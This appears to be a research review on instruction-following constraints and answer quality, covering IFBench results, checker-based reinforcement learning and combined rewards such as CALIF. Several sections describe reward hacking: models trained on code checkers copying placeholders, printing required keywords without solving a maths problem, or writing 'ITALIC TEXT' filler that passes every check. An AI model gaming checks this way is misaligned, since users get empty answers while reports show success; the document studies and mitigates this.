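A response can obey every constraint and still be rated poorly for different reasons. A constraint may rule out a good answer or make it somewhat worse. The model may also write a poor answer when the constraint allows a much better one. A single quality score doesn't show which of these happened.

### Frontier models on IFBench

Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench and found that models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. Checkers measured constraint satisfaction with loose scoring. Response quality was the average of three judges' ratings (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) of how well each response answered the request.

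The researchers also gave the models the requests without constraints, to check whether those that satisfied the most constraints were worse at answering questions. Without constraints, all the models scored highly. Adding the constraints lowered their scores, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with no added constraints by giving a substantive explanation, which judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it responded only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and averaged 2.00. If each judge gave one whole-number rating, none rated the explanation below 8 or the five numbers above 4, so the lower average wasn't due to one harsh judge.

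IFBench counts the five numbers as a success. This affects published comparisons. Yoon and colleagues report that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, assessed instruction following only by IFBench's constraint satisfaction scores.

A similar gap can appear when language models check the responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which covers medical and scientific questions, even strong judges using a list of criteria can favour responses that judges without the list rate worse overall.

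### Why obedient models can look worse

Part of the IFBench pattern would probably appear even if every model wrote the best possible compliant answer. Yoon and colleagues took their judging prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues, who gave the judge the request without the constraint. The prompt rewards creativity and depth, which it defines as covering the topic thoroughly and in enough detail. If a user sets a 50-word limit, a compliant response may therefore lose points for depth.

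Suppose such a judge gives 9 to a response that ignores the constraint and 7 to the best possible compliant response. A model that complies 40% of the time would average

$$0.4 \times 7 + 0.6 \times 9 = 8.2,$$

while a model that complies 80% of the time would average 7.4. The more obedient model has the lower score and the larger fall from 9, even though all its compliant answers are as good as they could be.

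Some IFBench constraints lower a response's score by far more than two points. One requires the model to output only a given sentence and ignore all other requests. Another requires it to repeat the request with a different first word and not answer it, and a third requires it to copy a span of words. A judge that sees only the original request will probably give a response that follows one of these constraints close to the minimum score. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but these three types are still on their published list.

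If IFBench's 58 constraint types appear about equally often, those three account for roughly 16 of its 300 prompts. A model that always obeyed them, and so scored 1 instead of 9 on those prompts, would lose about 0.4 points from its overall average.

In eleven other types, the request and the constraint form a single task. One such task is to count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7. A judge that received only "Count from 10 to 50" would mark the correct response as incomplete.

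Pyatkin and colleagues found in 2025 that the relationship between compliance and quality differs between models. They compared checker results with GPT-4.1's ratings for the IFBench responses of four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini, Qwen2.5-72B and Tulu 3 70B. Compliance correlated most positively with quality for Tulu and most negatively for Qwen. They conclude that Qwen tends to focus on the constraint at the expense of the request.

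The models may also have satisfied different constraints. A model that can follow only easy ones, such as including a keyword, loses little quality by doing so, while one that can also start each word with the next letter of the alphabet will produce some very odd answers. Comparing two models only on prompts where both complied would remove much of this difference.

### Separating the constraint's cost from the model's shortfall

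Let $Q_0$ be the rating of a model's answer to the bare request, $Q_c$ the rating of its compliant answer, and $Q^*$ the rating of the best compliant answer anyone could write. The fall in quality then has two parts:

$$Q_0 - Q_c = \underbrace{(Q_0 - Q^*)}_{\text{cost of the constraint}} + \underbrace{(Q^* - Q_c)}_{\text{model's shortfall}}$$

Here is how this might work for three IFBench constraints, with invented ratings:

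| Constraint | $Q_0$ | $Q^*$ | $Q_c$ | Why the rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request and don't answer it | 9 | 1 | 1 | No good answer was possible |
| Write every third word in French | 9 | 6 | 6 | The constraint made the answer harder to read |
| Include exactly five numbers | 9 | 9 | 2 | The model didn't write the answer it could have |

DeepSeek's response almost certainly resembles the last row, since most explanations can include exactly five numbers with little loss of quality. But Yoon and colleagues measured only $Q_0$ and $Q_c$, so their averages don't show how much of the overall fall the constraints themselves caused.

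A single good response that obeys a constraint shows that the constraint allows one. Yoon and colleagues give examples from differently trained versions of small models. In one, the task was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. Of two responses that passed the checker, one gave only the four names and scored 1, while the other included a short definition of each and scored 6.

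Another prompt asked the model to explain some computer code without using any word more than five times. The single word "config" and a three-sentence explanation both passed, but "config" scored 1 and the explanation scored 7. The model wrote the explanation before it was trained on constraint checkers, so it was capable of a better answer than "config".

Failing to find a good compliant answer is weaker evidence, because a better writer might succeed. Researchers could ask skilled people to write the best compliant answers they can and have the same judges rate them. If a human-written explanation with exactly five numbers scored 8.5, the constraint would account for at most 0.83 points of DeepSeek's 7.33-point fall, and the model's failure to write a better compliant answer would account for at least 6.5.

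AI judges complicate this comparison because they don't treat human and model writing alike. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had four judges compare models' responses directly with human-written ones, and all four strongly preferred the models'. A human-written compliant answer might therefore get a low rating for its style, which would overstate how much the constraint reduces helpfulness.

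Human raters would avoid that problem. A person could also edit the model's unconstrained answer until it complies, changing the style as little as possible. Lyu and colleagues also found that human-written answers were more useful as reference material for a judge than as competing answers. Including one in the prompt raised GPT-4's agreement with human annotators from 59.4% to 62.6%.

Changing what the judge receives or scores would help too. Researchers could have the judge rate each response with and without the constraint in its prompt. If the rating rose when the constraint was visible, the judge had probably been penalising something the user asked for. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) instead has models explain scientific concepts under a strict word limit and three judges score whether the explanations are correct. On such a scale, the 40-word explanation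 of the Moon's phases could earn full marks despite having less detail than the 59-word one.

### When models could have written more

Models can sometimes write a much fuller compliant answer than the one they give. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Token Away from Collapse* by banning either commas or the word "the" in answers from three small models. In one test, each model answered with the ban in the prompt. In another, it answered without the ban and then rewrote its answer to comply, with instructions to keep it comprehensive.

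The figures below are the length of the compliant answer as a share of the unconstrained one:

| Model | Ban in the prompt | Answer first, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

This is good evidence that the bans didn't force the models to be so brief, but the test used only ten requests and measured length, not quality. Also, only the rewriting instruction asked for a comprehensive answer, and adding those words to the original prompt might have recovered some of the lost text. Qwen recovered just 40% of its original length when it rewrote without commas, so that ban may have been difficult for it.

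Qwen's explanation of vaccines shows both kinds of loss. It was 402 words long without a constraint and 55 words long when Qwen couldn't use "the". Qwen's rewritten version had 323 words and kept all seven steps of the original explanation, but it often left out the article, as in "prompting immune system to identify". The ban didn't require an answer as short as 55 words, but it did make Qwen's prose more awkward. A better writer could have avoided some of that awkwardness by using plurals or "your immune system".

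Under an even milder constraint, models had to skip greetings and phrases such as "Certainly!" and start directly with the answer. Qwen's responses shrank from 448 words to 113 on average, and a GPT-4o judge rated them 40% less comprehensive. Llama's rating fell by 18%. A model can skip the greeting without cutting any of the explanation, although it might reasonably take "start directly" as a hint that the user wants a short answer.

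Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe the short answers as a planning failure. They predicted each response's length from the model's internal activity before it produced the first word, and these predictions explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length. But the test mixed prompts with and without the bans, so a predictor could do well just by detecting a ban and predicting a short response. This would work best for the models whose answers shrank most. The rewriting test is stronger evidence that the models could have written more.

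### When constraints lead to wrong answers

Constraints also make models get more answers wrong, so judges that reward length can't explain every fall in quality. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested this with mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that require several facts. They used only tasks that a model had already solved, and turned features of its correct answer, such as length, keywords and method, into five constraints. In a manual check, 195 of 200 constraints matched the original answer, so in nearly every case the model had already produced a correct answer that met the constraints.

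Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the tasks on average across the three subjects. GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3% and Qwen2.5-7B 65.4%. In a separate mathematics test with required keywords, eight models satisfied more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before.

The constraints cause only part of this loss. Qi and colleagues rewrote the mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained versions, without adding constraints. Qwen3-32B solved 95.5% of these, compared with 91.3% of the constrained problems, so about half of its loss appeared without a constraint. The share was more than half for four of the six models tested. The drop from rewording is large compared with the effect they were measuring, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible.

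Some drop is likely with any change to the prompt because the researchers kept only tasks the model had already got right, including some it may have solved by luck. The model may fail some of these on a second attempt, and it can't offset those failures by solving tasks it first got wrong, since the researchers left those out.

Some failures were also less serious than a wrong solution. In the 50 failures that Qi and colleagues inspected, responses commonly had the correct core solution but the wrong output format, such as missing units. The rest had errors in reasoning.

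Telling models to prioritize the correct solution over the constraints made little difference. Qwen3-32B solved 91.2% of the mathematics problems with that instruction and 91.3% without it. The instruction should have helped if models had simply treated the constraints as more important than the problem. Evidently, extra constraints can also disrupt a model's reasoning, so it may solve fewer problems even when it doesn't neglect the request.

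### How people rate shorter compliant answers

People also give lower ratings to answers that constraints have made shorter. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering rate 960 pairs of responses to the same request. The model had written one response freely and the other under a constraint, such as a ban on commas or bullet points. The raters didn't know about the constraints. This is how much lower they rated the constrained responses:

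| Model | Helpfulness | Comprehensiveness | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −17.1% | −17.4% | −6.0% | −8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −27.4% | −27.0% | −11.2% | −15.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −43.7% | −46.9% | −21.8% | −31.5% |

Llama and Qwen each averaged about 95% compliance across the eight constraints, although Llama followed the ban on colons only 66% of the time. Both are small, older models, but greater size alone doesn't seem to prevent constraints from making responses worse. In GPT-4o's ratings, comprehensiveness fell by 34.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 25.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

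Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that the raters were responding to lost information and not just to length, because ratings of information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of conciseness and readability. However, their average for information leaves out correctness, one of the four criteria they list for it. Including correctness reduces the range to about 1.3 to 2.0.

The comparison is also inconclusive because a response that contains more will naturally score higher for coverage and comprehensiveness. In a separate, more convincing check, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of unconstrained responses and found only 49.8% of them in the constrained versions. The shorter answers did leave out a lot, though this doesn't show how much of it a reader needed.

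Human raters who can't see the constraint, like AI judges who can't, may rate a response differently from the person who set the constraint. Someone who banned bullet points might accept a less detailed answer in return for ordinary paragraphs, or might be more annoyed than the raters were, since they never asked for less detail.

The size of the loss also depends on the scoring method. When GPT-4o mini scored Llama's responses one at a time, the constraints lowered quality by only 3.5%. When it compared each response with the unconstrained one, comprehensiveness fell by 23.4%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that a judge overlooks missing content when it has no fuller answer to compare against. That is plausible, but the judge's instructions also differed. The prompt for single responses covered clarity as well as depth, while the prompt for pairs specifically rewarded thoroughness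 and examples.

Yoon and colleagues' judges scored responses one at a time, so their average scores may understate how much content the frontier models left out. Scoring them separately also makes it harder to attribute DeepSeek's 2.00 to a judge's dislike of short answers.

People don't always prefer the longer response. Lyu and colleagues collected choices between pairs of responses, with the longer and shorter ones balanced against a common baseline, from annotators who could read the whole instruction. A rule that always chose the shorter response matched the annotators' choices 53.2% of the time, compared with 43.1% for a rule that always chose the longer one. For questions about a supplied text, the figures were 65.6% and 28.3%, while for brainstorming the longer response had a small advantage. The shorter responses may have been better in other ways, but their length didn't stop annotators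 from choosing them.

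## What happens when a model is trained on only one of the two signals?

Training on preferences often makes a model better at following constraints too, although it made one recent model family slightly worse at this. Training on checkers alone raises constraint satisfaction much further, but it can lower answer quality, sometimes so much that the model stops answering the request.

### Preference training

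The Tülu 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are a good place to look, because the developers released a version after each training stage. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. DPO on preference pairs comes next. Pyatkin and colleagues list these scores for the version with 8 billion parameters:

| | AlpacaEval | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
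| After SFT | 12.4 | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| After DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 |

The model passed about 45 more of IFEval's 541 prompts after DPO, and about 14 more of IFBench's 300. Preference training therefore doesn't have to harm constraint following. Responses that people or judges prefer often follow constraints better, so preference pairs can teach a model something about constraints even if nobody ran a checker on the pairs.

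Ai2's newer reasoning models went the other way. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that family, gives these results:

| | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, after SFT | 69.1 | 83.9 | 37.0 |
| 32B, after DPO | 78.6 | 80.6 | 34.4 |
| 7B, after SFT | 43.9 | 77.9 | 30.0 |
| 7B, after DPO | 50.6 | 75.9 | 28.3 |

The drops in score are small. On IFBench they amount to about eight prompts for the larger model and five for the smaller one, which could be chance. But IFEval scores typically vary by only about 0.9 points between runs of the same model, so the larger model's 3.3-point drop there is probably real.

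The preference data may explain the difference. For Tülu 3, a judge compared responses from a varied pool of models. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the preferred response always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The developers wanted pairs that differed in the quality of their reasoning, and they didn't filter the preferred responses for constraint compliance. Qwen3 32B scored 37.3 on IFBench, about the same as the larger Olmo model's score before DPO. On prompts as difficult as IFBench's, most of the preferred responses would break a constraint.

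The models' starting points may also matter. During SFT, the Olmo models had already trained on more than 350,000 examples of precise instruction following, from which the developers had used checkers to remove failed responses. Training on unchecked pairs could therefore erode more of this skill in the Olmo models than in Tülu 3. The published scores can't separate these two explanations.

### What the checker rewards

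In IF-RLVR, Pyatkin and colleagues add up a reward for each of a prompt's $n$ constraints:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the checker's verdict on constraint $i$, and the developer can set the multiplier $m_i$ and the weight $w_i$. If each product $m_i w_i$ equals $1/n$, the reward is the share of constraints met.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same prompt. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose the group consists of the four Moon responses:

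| Response | Reward | Difference from the average of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 40-word explanation | 1 | +0.25 |
| Circular answer | 1 | +0.25 |
| 59-word explanation | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Wrong answer in bullets | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Training would reinforce the circular answer as strongly as the good explanation. Over many prompts, empty answers can get more reward because they meet the constraints more easily. If a model's full explanations meet both constraints 70% of the time and its one-line answers meet them 98% of the time, the one-line answers get a higher average reward, with no penalty for their lack of content.

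Pyatkin and colleagues applied this training to the Tülu 3 model that had already been through DPO:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The model fell 12.2 points on AlpacaEval, losing more than half of what it had gained from DPO, though the paper describes the harm as slight. Few AlpacaEval prompts contain constraints of this kind, so following them can't explain much of the fall. If the model had learned to write less, the judge's preference for longer answers could account for some of it.

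One of their examples shows how severe the problem can be. The prompt describes a shop that sells 20 pots of flowers a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and 25 more pots for every yuan it takes off the price. The user asks which price cut maximises profit. The answer is 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. But the prompt also requires at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model repeatedly printed the required words in bold and never attempted the problem. These constraints make little sense for a maths problem, but a long worked solution could have met them all.

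The training algorithm also affects how much a model learns from checkers. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO on checker-built pairs, using the same prompts and checkers. Starting from the SFT model, DPO reached 76.9 on IFEval and GRPO reached 85.8. The gap was smaller on IFBench, where DPO scored 25.2 and GRPO scored 28.6.

DPO probably did worse because hard prompts yielded few usable pairs. The five models that supplied responses met all of a prompt's constraints only 6% to 26% of the time, and 54% of those fully correct cases had just one constraint. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. Only about 20% of its difficult instructions produced both a passing and a failing response, and the model's IFEval score fell from 72.6 to 71.5 with DPO.

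### Quality losses in five more settings

In 2026, Yoon and colleagues repeated IF-RLVR with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, and with the Tülu 3 model after DPO. They used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated how well the models' IFBench responses answered the requests.

Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in all five settings.

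Since obeying a constraint can itself lower the rating, it helps to separate the prompts by the checker's verdict before and after training:

| Checker's verdict before and after training | Average change in response quality |
|---|---|
| Failed, then passed | −2.05 |
| Passed both times | −1.26 |

Obeying the constraints could account for part of the 2.05-point drop on prompts where a model went from failing to passing. It can't readily account for the 1.26-point drop on prompts where the models met the constraints both before and after training, but still became worse at answering.

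The largest loss came on word-level constraints, such as a limit on how often any word may appear. The models did worst on these before training and improved most on them. Their responses became much shorter. Across all of IFBench, the average response from the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning off fell from 485 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 152. When asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the original model wrote eleven sentences and scored 5. The trained model wrote one sentence about relativistic speed and another saying that every sentence ended with an emoji, and scored 2.

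Yoon and colleagues gained little by strengthening the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the strongest setting they tried, this small model kept its original quality score of 3.98, but its constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

Three other benchmarks use broader criteria, which cover content and style as well as format. On these, models trained with IF-RLVR beat the original models in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Six of the 14 came from the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning on, and none came from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning off.

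Scores for usefulness and factual accuracy on ComplexBench, one of these benchmarks, show the same pattern. They fell by 0.7 and 4.0 points in the two settings with reasoning, and by 7.7 to 10.2 points in the three without it. Reasoning may help a model find an answer that satisfies both the request and the constraints. These are small models, though, and the results don't show how far a frontier model's scores would fall.

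### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B Think* lists three models with a version from each training stage: the 7B and 32B reasoning models and a 7B non-reasoning model. Yoon and colleagues compared three matched pairs of Olmo 3 models from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, RLVR raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench and lowered response quality.

The Olmo 3 results are weaker evidence about checkers, because Ai2 didn't train the models on constraints alone. According to *Olmo 3*, about 29% of the reinforcement learning prompts for the reasoning models tested precise instruction following, and a response earned a reward only if it met every constraint. Another 20% were general chat prompts, and a judge scored the responses. The rest covered mathematics and programming. Any of these types of prompt could have changed how the models answer.

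Ai2's own benchmark scores also differ between the two sizes:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B, after RLVR | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B, after DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| 32B, after RLVR (750 steps) | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B, after longer RLVR (2,300 steps) | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

RLVR more than reversed the losses that DPO had caused on IFEval and IFBench. The 7B model's AlpacaEval score held steady, so the lower quality of its IFBench responses may partly result from obeying more constraints. The 32B model's AlpacaEval score kept falling as training continued and ended at 69.1, the same as before DPO.

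### How often models exploit the checker

A lower quality rating can have many causes, so Guo and colleagues looked for exploitation directly. They wrote trap instructions that make it easy to satisfy the checker without doing the task. For example, if the prompt asks for a title in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as the format, a model can copy the placeholder instead of writing a title. Programs look for this and other patterns, such as dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the response shows at least one of these patterns. It was not part of the reward, so training did not reward the model for avoiding detection.

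When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on code-based checks alone, its hack rate peaked at 65.7%. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent high rates. In the reported results, adding a judge to check whether the response did what the user intended cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. Without that judge, a model scored 90.0% on IFEval, above the 86.5% cited for GPT-4o, but it often exploited the checks.

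The 65.7% is a peak figure from instructions that were traps, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of ordinary responses would be empty. The count also misses any trick outside the four patterns. But similar responses turned up on ordinary training prompts. One prompt asked the model to say whether a review of a closed restaurant was positive or negative and to explain its answer. The response had to be in capitals, use the letter "y" fewer than three times and put at least two pieces of text in italics. The model wrote "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY", which meets all three constraints.

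### When checker training carries over

Other results suggest that training on checkable constraints makes models better at following instructions in general. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, a different team from the one behind LLMBar, divided a training set of 22,000 examples by type of constraint. Code could check 22.3% of them, and Qwen3-32B judged the rest, which covered matters such as tone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

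| Constraints used in training | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5 | 28.9 | 44.0 | 61.4 |
| Checked by code | 80.8 | 31.6 | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| Scored by a judge | 77.8 | 27.9 | 47.0 | 68.7 |
| Both | 78.4 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 69.1 |

CFBench and FollowBench include many constraints that code can't check. The model trained only on code-checked constraints still improved on both, and did slightly better than the one trained only on judged constraints.

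Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of the rewards. In their tests against human labels, the code-based checkers caught 81.2% of the responses that broke a constraint. When Qwen3-32B assessed all of a response's judged constraints at once, it caught only 20.9% of the failures. A model trained with such a judge will often be rewarded for responses that break a constraint. The model trained on judged constraints earned higher rewards during training than the one trained on code-checked constraints, but it did worse on the benchmarks.

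They also claim that code-checked constraints consistently work better than a mixture, but their results don't support this. Code-checked constraints had the higher average for two of the four models they tested and the mixture for the other two, and every gap was below 0.6 points. Still, the code-checked examples did about as well with less than a quarter of the data.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the transfer to the model learning a general skill of following instructions. As evidence, they found that training on code-checked constraints shifted the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of a text influences the next word, away from the constraints and towards the request. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model can give a request more weight and still answer it badly. They also acknowledge that they have no definitive measure of the skill.

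They also cite a 76.8-point drop in mathematics as evidence that IF-RLVR damages general abilities, but that figure compares a fully trained Qwen2.5 model with one that Pyatkin and colleagues trained from the raw base model using IF-RLVR alone. The second model never had ordinary post-training, so its low score isn't evidence that IF-RLVR made it worse at mathematics.

### What could reconcile the results

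Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. CFBench and FollowBench mainly test whether a response satisfies its constraints, and a thin answer can do that. Zeng and colleagues reported writing quality only for their final method, which also uses some judged constraints, and it rose slightly from 5.9 to 6.0. A loss like the one Yoon and colleagues found could therefore have gone unnoticed in the model trained on code-checked constraints alone.

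This can't be the whole explanation, because both teams used FollowBench and got opposite results. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the share of instructions whose constraints Qwen2.5-7B fully met rose from 61.4% to 69.0%. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the same kind of score for Tülu 3 fell from 65.3% to 58.9%.

The amount of training is a plausible reason. Zeng and colleagues used about 4,900 code-checked examples and their model gained less than 3 points on IFBench, while Yoon and colleagues used 95,373 prompts and saw an average gain of 18. Other results fit this explanation. Tülu 3's developers included a short RLVR stage and, as Guo and colleagues note, stopped when general abilities began to decline. That stage raised IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4 and AlpacaEval from 33.5 to 34.5. With the 32B Olmo model, AlpacaEval fell further the longer RLVR went on. A model may first learn from checker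 training to follow constraints more carefully, and only with much more of it learn to neglect everything else.

The two teams also used different models, prompts and reward rules, so this remains a guess. The reward rule is probably not the main reason. Zeng and colleagues rewarded a response only when it met every constraint, while Yoon and colleagues gave partial credit. But Ai2 also used the all-or-nothing rule, and its models still lost quality on IFBench.

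More accurate checkers wouldn't remove the problem. The checkers in Zeng and colleagues' tests reached 96% precision against human labels of whether responses met the constraints. The "italic text" response did meet all three of its constraints, so a perfect checker would have rewarded it too. Constraint following can therefore carry over to new kinds of instructions while the answers get worse. To find out how often both happen, researchers could train one model on code-checked constraints and, at regular intervals, measure its FollowBench score and have people rate its answers to prompts without constraints.

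## Can a combined reward preserve both answer quality and constraint following?

A combined reward can improve a model's constraint following without much loss of answer quality, at least in small models. But where researchers also trained on checkers without the quality signal, the gain in constraint satisfaction was between about a third and three quarters smaller with the combined reward.

### Adding a reward model's score

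Pyatkin and colleagues kept the checkers and added a reward model trained on general preferences. If $V$ is the reward from the checkers and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward $F$ is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score.

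With one constraint, $V$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A good response that passes earns 2, a poor response that passes earns 0.5, and a response that fails earns 0 however good it is. So an empty answer that passes earns more than a good answer that fails. If all of a model's attempts at a hard prompt are either empty or non-compliant, training will push it towards the empty ones.

With two constraints, a good answer can make up for a violation. These are the rewards for the four Moon responses if $V$ is the share of constraints met and the reward model scores only the two good explanations above 7:

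| Response | $V$ | Reward model's score | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-word explanation | 1 | Above 7 | 2 |
| 59-word explanation | 0.5 | Above 7 | 1.5 |
| Circular answer | 1 | 7 or below | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer in bullets | 0.5 | 7 or below | 0 |

The 59-word explanation scores higher than the circular answer here only because it has no bullet points, as instructed. If the word limit were the only constraint, the explanation would score 0 and lose to the circular answer.

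Pyatkin and colleagues tried this reward on the Tülu 3 model that had already been through DPO:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept only 45% of the gain on IFEval and 24% of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe its instruction-following scores as slightly lower than with checkers alone, which understates a gap of almost 15 points on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of the gap, since they report this result after 1,100 steps and mention runs of 2,000 steps elsewhere.

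Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add the two signals together without a threshold. In their system, a language model picks out the constraints that code can test and writes a Python checker for each. If a checker crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system adds the average of the checkers' verdicts, which is between 0 and 1, to the score from the reward model ArmoRM. It can also add a score for factual accuracy, and all the weights are 1.

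Under this rule, breaking one of the Moon prompt's two constraints lowers the combined reward by 0.5 points. The 59-word explanation would beat the 40-word one whenever the reward model scored it more than 0.5 points higher. Reward models use different scales, so the same weights could enforce constraints strictly with one reward model and loosely with another.

The checkers helped the system choose between responses. Peng and colleagues built a test of 444 response pairs. They also named it IFBench, but it is unrelated to the benchmark in the table above. In 264 of the pairs, the worse response broke exactly one constraint. ArmoRM alone chose the better response in 59.5% of these, and the full system with GPT-4o mini did so in 78.0%. They also report that a model trained with DPO on the system's choices beat one trained on ArmoRM's choices on several benchmarks.

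### Using the original model to measure quality

Yoon and colleagues wanted a quality signal that didn't need a reward model or a judge. Their method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), starts from Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. The probability of a response given both the request and the constraints is proportional to the product of two other probabilities:

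$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x)$$

Bayes' rule also divides this product by the probability of the constraints given the request, but that is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. Taking logarithms of the product gives

$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

The left-hand term is high when the response meets the constraints, which is what checkers measure. They don't measure the right-hand term, which is high when the response would be a likely answer to the request alone. For example, the one-word answer "config" obeys a limit on repeated words but is a very unlikely reply to someone who asks what a piece of code does.

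To estimate the right-hand term, Yoon and colleagues use the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They calculate the average log-probability that this model gives to each token of the response when the prompt contains only the request:

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Values closer to zero mean more predictable text. When asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the original model wrote a response that averaged −1.25, equivalent to a probability of about 29% per token. The two-sentence response from the model trained on checkers alone averaged −5.05, or about 0.6% per token.

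Directly rewarding high likelihood made answers worse. Yoon and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model a bonus for any response that passed at least one check, and the bonus grew with the response's likelihood. The model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Response quality dropped from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10, below the 2.16 it reached with checkers alone.

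CALIF therefore gives a bonus only within a range of likelihoods. Before training, the original model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request alone. The method then calculates how likely each would be as an answer to the request alone. The response to the full prompt sets the lower bound, $\ell_0$, and the response to the bare request sets the upper bound, $\ell_1$. If $V$ is the share of constraints met, the reward is

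$$r = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response that meets no constraints always earns 0. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, no response earns the bonus.

Suppose the bounds for the Moon prompt are −1.5 and −0.9. Here are three responses that meet both constraints, with invented likelihoods:

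| Response | Average log-probability | Position | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about bicycles | −4.0 | Below the range | 1 |
| The 40-word explanation | −1.2 | Within the range | 1.1 |
| "The Moon has phases" twelve times | −0.4 | Above the range | 0 |

Even a bonus of 0.1 can affect training because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If they all meet the same constraints, the bonus determines which ones GRPO reinforces. But it can't make up for a violation. With at most five constraints per training prompt, each was worth at least 0.2. A response that meets fewer constraints can score higher only if the one that meets more is above the range and receives a reward of 0.

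Likelihood is also a rough measure of quality. The circular answer about the Moon is ordinary, fluent English, so it could fall within the range and receive as much reward as the 40-word explanation.

### What CALIF gains and gives up

These are the average results on IFBench for the five model settings from the earlier comparison, with quality ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
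|---|---|---|
| Original models | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Checkers alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

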